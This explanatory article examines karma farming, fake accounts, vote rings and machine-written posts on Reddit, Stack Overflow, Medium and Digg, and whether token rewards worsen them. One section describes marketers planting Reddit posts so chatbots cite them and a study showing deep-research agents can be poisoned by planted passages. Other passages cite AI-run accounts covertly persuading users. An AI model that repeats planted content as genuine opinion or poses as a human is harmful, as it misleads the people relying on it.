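# Karma farming and bot-generated posts: do token rewards make them worse?

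## What are karma and token rewards, and why does anyone farm them?

Karma is a running score that a website gives an account, based mostly on other users' votes on what the account posts. Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, and Slashdot, a technology news site, call it karma; Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, calls it reputation. Ordinary karma has no official price. Some sites also pay contributors in money or in tokens, which are digital units that the holder can sell on a market.

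Karma farming means posting or trading votes to raise a karma score for its own sake, or to get whatever it can be exchanged for, with no interest in the community. The practice is about as old as karma scores. In *CowboyNeal Speaks*, Slashdot's interview with one of its staff, a reader asked who the reigning "Karma Whore King" was. CowboyNeal did not know, because the site had by then capped karma at 50.

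### How votes become a score

Sites use scores to decide which posts readers see first, to recognise people who contribute, and to let accounts with a good record do more. Slashdot began scoring comments because its staff could no longer read them all. By 1999 readers were posting thousands of comments a day, and the site relied on readers to sort them. *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), written by the site's founder, Rob Malda, under his username, sets out the rules. Every comment had a score between −1 and 5. Comments from logged-in users normally started at 1 and anonymous ones at 0. The software picked regular readers to moderate and gave each of them five points, which expired after three days. Each point could raise or lower one comment's score by one, and readers could hide comments below a score they chose.

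Karma was an account's record on Slashdot. Good karma could start an account's comments at a score of 2, while negative karma barred the account from moderating. Slashdot also excluded the newest few thousand accounts from moderating, so that nobody could open accounts just to get that power. In the help page *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, Slashdot's staff call karma "just an integer in a database" and tell users not to worry too much about it.

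Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and the site ranks them by score and age. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, two posts both have a score of 8, and the one from 30 minutes ago ranks above the one from an hour ago. A post therefore needs an ever-higher score to stay at the top of its forum, so early votes matter a great deal. An account's karma grows with the votes on its posts and comments, though not one for one. Reddit's help pages, quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained*, describe karma as "only an approximate reflection" of upvotes.

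Stack Overflow gives users specific rights when they reach set scores. The writer of an answer gets 10 points for each upvote and 15 more if the person who asked the question accepts the answer. An older table on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss Stack Overflow and its sister sites, lists the scores users used to need: 15 to vote up, 50 to comment anywhere, 125 to vote down, 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review, 3,000 to vote to close a question, and 10,000 to use a set of moderator tools.

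In a field experiment reported in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2024) found that a single upvote made ordinary Stack Overflow contributors more likely to answer another question. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang sampled 12,182 users who had recently posted a decent answer and gave about half of them, chosen at random, one anonymous upvote. Within three weeks, 30.5% of the upvoted users had answered another question, compared with 26.1% of the rest. The gap was still there four months later, and the quality of the answers held steady.

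Jiang then fitted a model to separate the wish for recognition from the wish for privileges. It estimates that the share of users willing to answer would fall to 26% of its normal level without recognition, and to 84% without the privileges. The experimental result doesn't depend on the model's assumptions as these estimates do, and it is enough to show that points with no monetary value change what honest people do. People who run farms have no use for recognition and do it for the privileges or for money.

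### Points, cash and tokens

Ordinary Reddit karma and Stack Overflow reputation are unpriced points, which the sites will not exchange for money. Cash rewards are payments in ordinary money for posts, views or votes. Reddit began offering them in 2023 through its Contributor Program. Users gave an award called gold to posts they liked, and Reddit paid the poster for it. Under the launch terms in Neowin's *Reddit announces Contributor Program, making karma actually mean something*, posters with between 100 and 4,999 karma got $0.90 per gold, and those with more than 5,000 got $1, provided they received 10 gold within 30 days. The program was open only to adults, and at first only to those in the United States, according to Engadget's *Reddit turns top contributors' Reddit Gold into real-world money*. Karma gained an indirect monetary value because it determined who could be paid and at what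 rate.

A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company has to run it. The owner controls tokens through a wallet, a program that stores the secret key for moving them. Anyone can set up a wallet in minutes, usually without showing identification, and one person can set up a hundred. The owner can send tokens from the wallet to an exchange and sell them for whatever buyers will pay at that moment.

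Suppose a site awards 500 tokens for a popular post. The post earns $10 if each token is worth two cents, $100 if each is worth twenty cents, and nothing if nobody wants the token. The site decides how many tokens to award, but it doesn't set their price. Steemit, a blogging site, began paying writers in tokens in 2016, and Reddit tied tokens to karma in a few of its forums between 2020 and 2023. Both based payments on users' votes, so upvotes raised payments as well as scores.

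### What a farm wants with a score

A farm is a person or group that runs many accounts to collect karma or the benefits it brings. These are Sybil accounts, meaning that one party runs them all while pretending they belong to different people. A vote ring is a group of accounts that upvote one another by arrangement. It can consist of a farm's Sybil accounts or the genuine accounts of separate people who agree to trade votes.

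Farms use scores in four ways, the most basic of which is to gain access to places that restrict new accounts. Many Reddit forums block posts from accounts with little karma. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) likens karma to a bouncer that also stops plenty of genuine newcomers, and in August 2026 Reddit was planning to rely less on karma and account age and more on its own abuse detection. In its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow defended its old reputation requirements as a practical answer, in their time, to "spam and bad actors", but it had also lowered them for commenting and voting because they kept new people from contributing. The company introduced "free votes" for users below the old thresholds (Stack Overflow, 2025) and opened its public chat rooms, which used to require 20 points, to every registered user (Stack Overflow, 2026).

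Stack Overflow badly needs newcomers. Its users asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). Lower entry requirements give farms less reason to collect points to get in, but don't affect the other uses of points.

Karma also makes an account look like it belongs to a real, established user, so a product mention posted from it looks less like an advertisement than the same words from a new account. 404 Media reported that ReplyGuy, a service that plants mentions of its clients' products in online conversations, advertised a "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts" to post from.

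People also farm karma for the power to promote other posts. On Stack Overflow, earning that power used to take real work. Before casting the roughly 6,000 upvotes in the experiment, Jiang had to open accounts and spend months answering programming questions until each account had earned the right to vote. Voting on Reddit is easier, and the company removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

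Adweek's *A Redditor Just Showed How Easily the Site Can Be Manipulated* describes an older case that shows what such a push can earn. A video of a baby orangutan building a tower of blocks reached second place on Reddit's main video forum within an hour. The footage was really of the ape taking the tower apart, played in reverse. One user noticed that the poster was a two-month-old account with some karma and no other posts, and guessed that somebody had wiped its history and sold it. By the next morning the video had 160,000 views. YouTubers in the discussion put the advertising income at about $6 per thousand views, or roughly $1,000 in total, and a strong Reddit account cost less than $200. Nobody proved that the account had been sold, but the potential profit is a reason someone might buy an account full of otherwise worthless points.

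A planted post can now reach people who never open Reddit, because chatbots can repeat what it says. Chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other source, according to company executives and outside studies in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Brands reportedly flood the site with mentions of their products so that chatbots will repeat them, which marketers call "answer engine optimization", as Tech Brew explained.

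Finally, people can exchange karma for money, either unofficially, by selling the account, or officially, through a cash or token scheme. If the points have no price, a farm has to find a customer who wants to buy an account or have a product promoted. If the reward is a token, the farm can sell it on an existing market, as long as someone is buying.

### Bots, deception and machine-written text

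A bot is an account that software operates, so it can post or vote without a person behind each action. Many bots are legitimate and useful, such as those that answer routine questions or remove posts that break a forum's rules. In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy of giving permitted bots an "App" label and removing harmful ones, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). In unclear cases, Reddit may ask for evidence that a human is present, such as a passkey or a face scan on the user's own phone. The labels appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label may not always distinguish bots from people, since a volunteer moderator who uses a small script for repetitive chores could get one despite typing every comment by hand.

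People can also deceive without automation. Someone who runs fifty accounts by hand is deceiving everyone who reads them, and would pass a passkey check fifty times, because a passkey shows that a human is there but not which human. Some deception also isn't farming. In April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich published the results of a test in which AI-run accounts tried to change the opinions of Reddit users who did not know they were part of a study. The accounts hid what they were, but the researchers wanted data on persuasion rather than points. Social Media Today describes the anger that followed.

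Machine-written text is a separate matter. Anyone, including a sincere user who wants help with English, can ask a text-generating model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write a post. Reddit has no plans to act against such posts across the site, though individual forums may set their own rules. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman calling AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He said the company's concern for now was whether a live human was behind the account. People use "AI slop" to mean low-quality machine-made content published in bulk, and Huffman replied to complaints about it that "before there was AI slop, there was slop." Plenty of farmed material contains no generated text. Whoever posted the orangutan needed only somebody else's video and a way to play it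 backwards.

### What would count as worse

Token rewards could make farming worse in at least four senses: more posts, lower quality, more fake accounts, or more harm to readers. A study of one does not show whether the others occur. In Jiang's study, upvotes produced more answers with no loss of quality, which most people would call an improvement. A site can also get worse to read without gaining posts, if farmed posts drive out real ones.

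Fake accounts are hard to count because outsiders mostly see the ones a site has caught. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, a figure that would rise if farms grew or if detection improved. PPC Land added a note to its article explaining that the number reflected a long-standing operation, not an increase. Harm to readers depends on how much spam they see, and MediaPost reports that Reddit's newer AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. Exposure can fall even as the number of fake accounts rises, if filters catch most of them before anyone reads their posts.

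Farms operated on sites with unpriced points long before anyone could sell a token, so finding farms on a site that pays in tokens is little evidence that tokens make farming worse. Measuring a token's effect would require comparing the community with how it would have been at the same time if it had offered only unpriced points, or cash. Nobody can observe that directly, and it is harder to estimate because capable text-generating models reached the public in late 2022, when several token schemes were already running. If a site launched a token in 2023 and had filled with junk by 2024, the cause might be the token, the chatbots, or both.

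## How do farms work where points have no official price?

A farm whose points have no official price needs customers, who may buy its accounts, buy votes from those accounts, or pay it to promote something. Two reporters paid to reach the top of a Reddit forum in 2016, and a Russian operation was building up Reddit accounts before that. On Stack Overflow, people cheat for points without any apparent customer.

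### The life of a farmed account

Some farmed accounts originally belonged to someone else. The Reddit promoter described in Vice's *Inside a Reddit Sockpuppet Operation* used some hacked accounts and seems to have lost them when their passwords changed. Other accounts are new. These cost almost nothing, but many forums won't let them post and readers have no reason to trust them, so the farm gives them a history.

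The easiest way to farm points is to reuse posts that have already worked. Adweek describes accounts that repeatedly post old content, and a common theory that software picks which past successes they repeat. Farms can copy comments and answers too. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) quotes a user who answered a question with a 50-point reward. Just before the offer ran out, a new account posted nearly the same answer with a few names changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes.

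Accounts can also raise one another's scores. Another complaint in the study describes what looked like many students from one university who had opened dozens of accounts. Some accounts asked terrible questions, others answered them with mostly plagiarised text, and all of them voted for one another.

A slower method is to play a character that a forum will like. In April 2018 Reddit suspended 944 accounts that it suspected belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation in St Petersburg. It left their histories public, and DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) examines them. The most successful account, u/rubinjer, reached 99,493 karma by posing as a vocal Trump supporter and posting memes in pro-Trump and anti-Hillary Clinton forums. A much smaller account mixed a few political posts with cats, jokes and recipes. The operators presumably cared more about spreading their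 politics than about karma, but they earned karma as a farm would, by posting what each forum already upvoted.

Most of their 944 accounts failed; 662 had no karma and eight had negative scores. Only 13 had more than 10,000, so u/rubinjer was far from typical. Before the 2016 election, Reddit had already banned over half of the accounts with positive scores, but u/shomyo, opened in 2010, reached 48,619 karma and lasted until the day of the announcement.

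Once an account has a history, its owner can use it or sell it. The account may not need to survive long after that. Moderators took the reversed orangutan video off the front page of Reddit's video forum within seven hours, when it had nearly 18,000 views, but most of its views came afterwards.

### Running many accounts at once

The promoter in Vice's article, who went by "Aaron", sent spreadsheets to a Reddit moderator while trying to recruit helpers, and the moderator published them. The spreadsheets list accounts that upvoted posts about particular cryptocurrencies, along with flattering blog articles. On a cryptocurrency forum, Aaron offered any project "access to thousands of potential investors through mass-promotion". Reddit karma had no price, but Aaron was looking for customers in an industry that issued tokens, so token money could pay for farming even on forums that didn't give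 out tokens.

The spreadsheets list more than 100 accounts as banned, restricted or otherwise damaged. Some had posted too much, and others had been reported as spam. Aaron made notes on many of them in a column headed "Lesson Learned". Vice checked many of the accounts and found that they existed and had behaved as the spreadsheets described. Reddit said it had caught the user before they could disrupt the wider community. That may be true, but the records also show that Aaron could lose a hundred accounts and learn from the losses.

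Thinkst, a South African security research company, planted fake accounts itself, so it knew the total, whereas counts of fake accounts usually cover only the ones a site catches. *Censorship 2.0* (Asohan, 2015) describes the aim of the research, presented at a 2014 conference, as learning how a government or company might use false identities to steer public discussion. A later Vice article reports that Thinkst ran 50 fake accounts on r/netsec, a Reddit computer security forum with more than 130,000 subscribers, and easily got posts onto the forum's front page, and that moderators identified only 20 of the accounts.

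The researchers had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers and far more activity. They could still bury posts there, and in one case pushed a post's score down from 70 to 30. This was a small test more than a decade ago, so the result of 20 out of 50 is weak evidence about Reddit's defences today. But it shows that people who read a specialist forum closely can miss most of the fakes in it.

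A farm doesn't need to supply all of a post's votes. It pays for the first few, and if the post catches on, real readers add the rest. Tim Weninger, a researcher, wrote a program that cast random votes on recent Reddit posts, and found that one vote noticeably changed how other people voted. "It only takes three or four or five votes to have a sizable impact," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). Collins's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* also describes experiments in which a single random vote had a big influence.

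### Gaming reputation on Stack Overflow

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made a close study of cheating for unpriced points. They searched two sites where users discuss Stack Overflow's rules for the words "voting ring", and read 1,697 of the 8,551 posts that came up. Seventy-four described a way of gaming reputation. The researchers sorted these into six types:

- **Voting rings:** friends, or several accounts belonging to one person, upvote one another.
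- **Bounty gaming:** users can offer some of their own points, called a bounty, for an answer. Gamers give the bounty to a friend, or use it as an excuse for friends to upvote the question.
- **Badge hunting:** a group votes a question down and an answer to it up, to win a badge meant for good answers to bad questions.
- **Edit gaming:** users make pointless changes to other people's posts, because each accepted edit earns two points.
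- **Revenge voting:** users downvote someone's posts after a quarrel.
- **Closing rings:** a group gets someone's questions closed. Users suspected that such groups existed but weren't sure they meant harm.

Voting rings came up most often, which is expected because the search was for "voting ring". The 74 posts are also complaints, so they show what users noticed rather than how common each type was.

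Few of the complaints explain what the cheaters wanted. In one, a user with a high score gave bounties to a friend who needed more points to get moderation powers. Programmers also want employers to notice them, and a high score may help. Either would be reason enough to cheat even if nobody bought the points.

The researchers then looked for cheats in Stack Overflow's public data. The data doesn't show who voted for whom, so they had to infer rings from who answered whom. They took the 21,072 users who had answered a question from someone who had also answered one of theirs, and drew a link for each answer. A standard algorithm divided this network into groups whose members interacted more than chance would predict. The researchers flagged groups with no outside links that also met another criterion, such as answering very quickly, accepting every answer, or posting nearly identical questions.

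The most accurate version of the detection method looked for isolated groups that had exchanged at least eight answers, each posted within 24 hours of its question. It found 37 groups with 111 members in total. To check the result, the researchers looked at Stack Overflow's vote cancellations and found that the site had cancelled votes received by 73% of those members. In most groups with a penalised member, the site had cancelled votes while the group was still trading answers.

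A second method was to look for sudden jumps in reputation. It compared each user's gain between two data releases, three months apart, with the average gain among active users, which was about 15 points. A user's score was the difference between the two gains divided by the average. The lowest cut-off was a score of 28, or a gain of about 435 points, and 20,566 users reached it. The highest was 130, or nearly 2,000 points, and 1,858 users reached it. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for 61% of a sample from the first group and 87% of a sample from the second.

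The 87% is probably the weaker evidence of cheating, though it looks stronger. An honest, busy user could pass the lowest cut-off with 44 upvotes in three months, at 10 points each. Stack Overflow also takes points back when somebody who voted for a user closes their account, so a user with thousands of upvotes will eventually lose a few that way. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues think such cases are rare, and call the users they confirmed "probable" frauds. But the users confirmed by the second method had about 19,000 points on average and had lost 147 (less than 1%), compared with about 5,500 points and a loss of 260 (nearly 5%) for those confirmed by the first.

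Neither method can show how much cheating there was. Stack Overflow deletes the records of users it bans, so the worst offenders were missing from the data. Rings that both the site and the researchers missed don't appear either. Many of those who remained had lost points several times, in one case 78 times, and were still active.

### What the buyers want

Advertisers want recommendations that look like they came from satisfied customers. ReplyGuy sells such mentions, although Reddit has banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder showed off as examples, according to 404 Media. The Hustle's *#Fakecomments* explains that some agencies offer similar work as "reputation management".

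A promoted post can also make a product easier to find through Google, since search engines may rank a Reddit discussion above a company's own page. Vice concluded that better search rankings were a main purpose of Aaron's operation. A buyer who wants those rankings can benefit from a post even if few Reddit users see it.

Political customers want attention, and hope journalists will take a popular post as a sign of public opinion. In an account published by The Next Web (2017), the public relations firm Hack PR describes buying upvotes to push a story to the top of Reddit's main politics forum. More than 50 media outlets covered it within days. The firm had also sent the link to over 20,000 media contacts, so the coverage can't be credited to the votes alone. A PR firm also has reason to make its own stunt sound effective.

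Scammers need accounts too. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes bought accounts as central to online scams. However, its data covers the price and stock of accounts, so it doesn't show how many buyers are scammers.

### Getting quoted by chatbots

The newest customers want chatbots to repeat what they post. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use Reddit's content, and their chatbots may present a planted comment as the opinion of ordinary people. Shanzila Ahmed, founder of the marketing agency ReachLLM, said in a July 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit had since removed some of those posts, but Ahmed kept publishing so that there would always be something new to cite. Some clients had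 started their own forums on niche subjects, which made them the moderators.

This can crowd out real discussion. In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, including those from honest users. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators blamed companies trying to get into chatbots' answers, as well as a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use.

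The tactic can work, at least in tests. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. Across 176 questions, sites where anyone can post supplied 17–23% of the pages that three openly available systems retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial ones. A short planted passage often changed the answer if the search engine passed it on. These figures cover all such sites, not just Reddit.

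Reddit's value to these customers can fall quickly. The marketing company Profound put Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations at 1.8% in June 2025 and 1.2% that October, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Reddit citations in ChatGPT's search answers dropped sharply again in August 2026, for reasons nobody had fully explained, according to Southern's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (2026). Buyers of planted posts are betting that chatbots will keep choosing sources the same way.

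It isn't clear that chatbots have increased the total amount of farming. Reddit is catching more spam than it used to, but told Bloomberg this was mainly because its tools had improved. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, and outsiders can't check it.

### What accounts and votes cost

Most published prices come from sellers. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) collects several from their websites. The best-known figures from buyers come from Jay McGregor and a colleague named Harper, the two reporters who tested the market in 2016. According to The Daily Dot, they found that older accounts and those with more karma cost more.

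| Product | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit account, depending on age and karma | $10–$150 | Reporters' investigation, 2016 (The Daily Dot) |
| "Strong" Reddit account | Under $200 | Remark in a news story (Adweek) |
| New Reddit account | $0.09 | Seller's listing, November 2026 (Novaknown) |
| Reddit account opened in 2022 | $0.56 | Seller's listing, November 2026 (Novaknown) |
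| One post from an account with at least 500 karma | $15 | Seller's listing, November 2026 (Novaknown) |
| One upvote | $0.02 | Seller's listing, November 2026 (Novaknown) |

The table doesn't show that prices have collapsed since 2016, because the 56-cent listing gives the account's age but promises no particular karma, while the reporters priced accounts with both. Nobody bought the products in the November 2026 listings to see whether they worked. Novaknown calculates that 40 cents' worth of upvotes would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote, but the calculation only multiplies an advertised price by a number of votes. The votes might never arrive, or Reddit might cancel them.

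Retellings disagree even about what the reporters bought. They spent about $200 and got a fake news story onto the front page of r/UnitedKingdom. SiliconANGLE writes that the reporters bought fake accounts and used them to vote for the story themselves, while Novaknown writes that they paid an agency to do the job.

The Cambridge team's index tracks what vendors charge to get a fake account past a website's text-message check. The price averaged $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. The team also tested the service by trying to verify fake American Facebook accounts, and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If a ten-cent verification works 21% of the time and the vendor gives no refunds, each working account costs about 48 cents. The researchers didn't publish a comparable test for Reddit, so nobody can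 say how far the advertised price of a Reddit verification is from the real cost of a working account.

The number of farmed accounts is just as uncertain. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified and rated at least ten times. They found that the number of active bots began falling in early 2022. The decline is mostly among bots that people knew about and liked. Sun and colleagues warn that they probably undercounted covert, harmful bots, which may delete their accounts before ten people have rated them.

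## What did text-generating models change?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone could then get a fluent post on almost any subject by asking for it. Earlier software had also written posts, but mostly badly. For farms, the main change was that a new post written to fit a particular discussion now cost almost nothing. They still had to get accounts and votes.

### The cost of a new post

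Before chatbots, karma farms could copy old posts cheaply, but a site or a suspicious reader could search for the original. Farms could also hire people to read discussions and write fitting replies. This left no original to find, but it was slow and the farms had to pay wages.

If a hired writer earns $10 an hour and writes 20 short replies in that time, each reply costs 50 cents. Companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text, and at $10 per million words, a 100-word reply costs a tenth of a cent. Including the discussion in the model's input adds a little to that. Even so, text is now probably the cheapest thing a farm needs. At the prices sellers advertised in November 2026, one Reddit upvote costs the same as 20 model-written replies, and a new account costs the same as 90.

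Checks for copied text look for long runs of words that match an earlier post. They do little against model-generated posts, because a model usually words the same answer differently each time. They still catch farms that copy earlier posts.

Text-generating models also let one operator run more characters. A person who writes for fifty accounts tends to repeat favourite phrases, and close readers of a forum may notice. A model can follow a separate description for each account, so one writes like a retired nurse and another like a student short of money. The operator can still reveal that the accounts are linked by logging in to all of them from one computer or having them all vote for the same posts.

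The service ReplyGuy advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". In the demonstration that 404 Media describes, a customer enters a company's name and web address, and the software suggests keywords, finds matching conversations and posts replies that mention the product. One example was a long comment recommending a debt consolidation programme. ReplyGuy's founder, Alexander Belogubov, had a second company, Stealth Marketing, that made similar promises. ReplyGuy told customers that many of its replies would get lots of upvotes, but offered only a few examples as evidence.

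Some people generate posts even though they have nothing to sell. 404 Media also mentions complaints about users who had ChatGPT invent stories for personal-advice forums such as r/AITAH, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A good story there can earn a lot of karma, and readers can't check whether the quarrel happened.

### Stack Overflow bans generated answers

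Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot came out. They explained on the site's discussion forum that people were posting thousands of these answers, which often looked right but were wrong. Spotting a bad one took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers doing this couldn't keep up. The moderators said they would penalise people for posting generated answers, even otherwise acceptable ones.

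ChatGPT made it much easier to write answers, but not to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later had the same trouble with generated bug reports from people hoping for a cash reward. Stack Overflow offered only points, but someone could paste twenty questions into the chatbot, post whatever came out, and collect points for every upvote from a reader who didn't test the answer. Nobody established how many posters were after points. Some were surely experimenting with a new tool, or thought they were helping.

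The moderators then had to decide which answers a model had written. In June 2023 many of them went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-written. The company argued that moderators were punishing innocent people. Researchers who measure machine-written text have the same problem, because they seldom know who wrote a post.

### How much machine-written text have researchers found?

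*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three sites over nearly three years. It used about 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, and 982,000 Reddit comments.

The researchers trained a detector on human writing and on text from 12 models, including posts that the models wrote or polished in the style of each site. Some of the human writing was posted to the same sites between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots were common. The detector classified 97.9% of a test set correctly. The table gives the share of posts it flagged as machine-written and how often it wrongly flagged human writing from each site.

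| Site | January 2022 | Highest month | Last month studied | Human posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% (August 2023) | About 20% (October 2024) | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.95% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

The January 2022 figures are probably almost all false positives, since few people had a capable model then. These errors hardly matter for Medium, but they matter a great deal for Reddit, where the detector was flagging about 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT existed. Subtracting that from 2.45% leaves roughly one comment in a hundred.

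Medium's share jumped to 10% in December 2022, passed 30% by July 2023 and then rose slowly. Quora's share rose just as fast, but then fell by about half.

The average share of machine-written comments on Reddit hides large differences between forums. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments posted in 51 forums between 2022 and 2024, and kept the 9 million that were long enough to judge. They ran these through Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a small language model to test whether a text's wording is unusually predictable. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%.

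The share peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and at 6.3% in r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, in July 2023. It never passed 1.3% in r/politics. These figures are cautious, and lowering the cut-off from 99% to 95% doubled the overall estimate.

About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments, which made up only 10% to 40% of what these users wrote. These users look more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than like farms of fully automated accounts, but the share could also be low because a strict detector would miss much of a bot's output.

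*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) casts some doubt on the detector, Fast-DetectGPT, which could reliably recognise comments from only one of the models tested. The study used Fast-DetectGPT and a second detector, Binoculars, on 223,775 comments from 149 forums. It compared forums where people ask for information with other forums, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no extra rise in machine-written comments in the information-seeking forums. This doesn't rule out a rise on Reddit as a whole, because an equal increase in both groups would cancel out.

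Machine-written text has also spread well beyond sites with votes and points. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million web pages captured between 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for their detectors' errors, they estimate that 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited by August 2026. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. A Pew Research Center study reported by Fortune (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of pages collected in July 2026. Pew looked only at pages in English and, according to Visokay and colleagues, didn't correct for its detector's errors.

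### Do sites that pay have more of it?

Medium pays writers out of its readers' subscriptions, and Quora has run several payment schemes. Most Reddit commenters in the study by Sun and colleagues could earn only karma. Writers who are paid for being read have a reason to publish more than they could write alone, so the higher shares of machine-written text on Medium and Quora are what we would expect if money attracted it.

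There are also other reasons to expect these results. The Medium texts were whole articles and the Reddit texts were comments, and people have more use for a chatbot when writing an article than when adding a short comment. Medium's shares of generated text were highest in technology and software development, whose writers probably tried chatbots early. Quora launched its own chatbot service, Poe, in 2023. Sun and colleagues suggest that this raised the share of generated answers at first, and that the share then fell as users found Poe disappointing.

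The team also picked 1,000 Medium authors who had published at least ten articles and whose work the detector had flagged. Among those with no more than 1,000 followers, it flagged 54% of articles on average, and the share was lower for authors with more followers. The authors with fewer followers may be people trying to make money through volume, or beginners who lack confidence in their writing. A better test would compare paid and unpaid writers on the same site, but the study didn't separate them.

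More recent figures make pay look less important. Pangram, which sells AI detection, launched a browser extension in April 2026 that checks posts as people scroll. Its first report covers 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, according to PPC Land, all from users who agreed to share their data. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* and count only posts Pangram judged entirely machine-written.

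| Site | 50–250 words | Over 250 words | Main way to earn money directly from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | Usually none |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | Share of readers' subscriptions |
| X | 9% | 29% | Revenue sharing for eligible accounts |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | Cash for eligible users' awards |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | Subscriptions to the writer |

LinkedIn, a networking site for professionals, has the highest shares although it doesn't normally pay people to post. Substack, where some newsletter writers make their living, has the lowest share among long posts. People can still be rewarded for posting on LinkedIn, since a post can bring in a job or a client. LinkedIn also made generating posts very easy. It offered an AI writing assistant for years and removed it from the post button only in May 2026, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing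 Data Suggests*.

Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, and Columbia Journalism Review cites a University of Chicago study that found almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. The sample of readers is a bigger weakness, because people who install an AI detector aren't typical. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, thinks they see less generated text than most people because they block the accounts that post it.

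Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written but found far more generated text in the posts that start discussions. Sun's team studied only comments, so their low figure for Reddit may exclude the part of the site where generated text was most common.

### Digg's two months

Digg was an early site for sharing and voting on links. It opened in 2004, a year before Reddit, and had 40 million monthly users at its peak, according to Fortune (2025). Its owners broke it up and sold it in 2012. In 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. They planned for people and AI tools to moderate it together, and charged for early access before opening it to everyone.

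Digg's open beta began on 14 January 2026. Spammers arrived within hours, according to a memo from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). They had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Google ranks a page partly by which sites link to it, so a link on an old, well-known site can improve a page's ranking even if no one clicks on it.

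Mezzell wrote that "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" followed. An AI agent is a text-generating model connected to tools, so that it can post and vote by itself. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own software and outside companies' products to find more, but couldn't keep up. Mezzell said Digg gave up because it could no longer trust its votes and comments to be real. He added, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, that bots were a problem for the whole internet but hurt Digg more "because trust is the product". The company laid off much of its staff and closed the site on 13 March, though TechSpot (2026) puts the closure a day later.

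Digg had no token and its votes had no price, but the links alone were enough to attract spammers. The case doesn't show whether a token would have attracted more.

Bots may not have been the only reason Digg failed. In the same memo, quoted in PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026), Mezzell admitted that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already had. The two problems probably made each other worse, since Reddit can absorb some fake votes but a new site has few genuine ones to outweigh them. Digg didn't publish figures on how many of the banned accounts used text-generating models and how many ran simple scripts, so Mezzell's description of them as sophisticated is hard to check.

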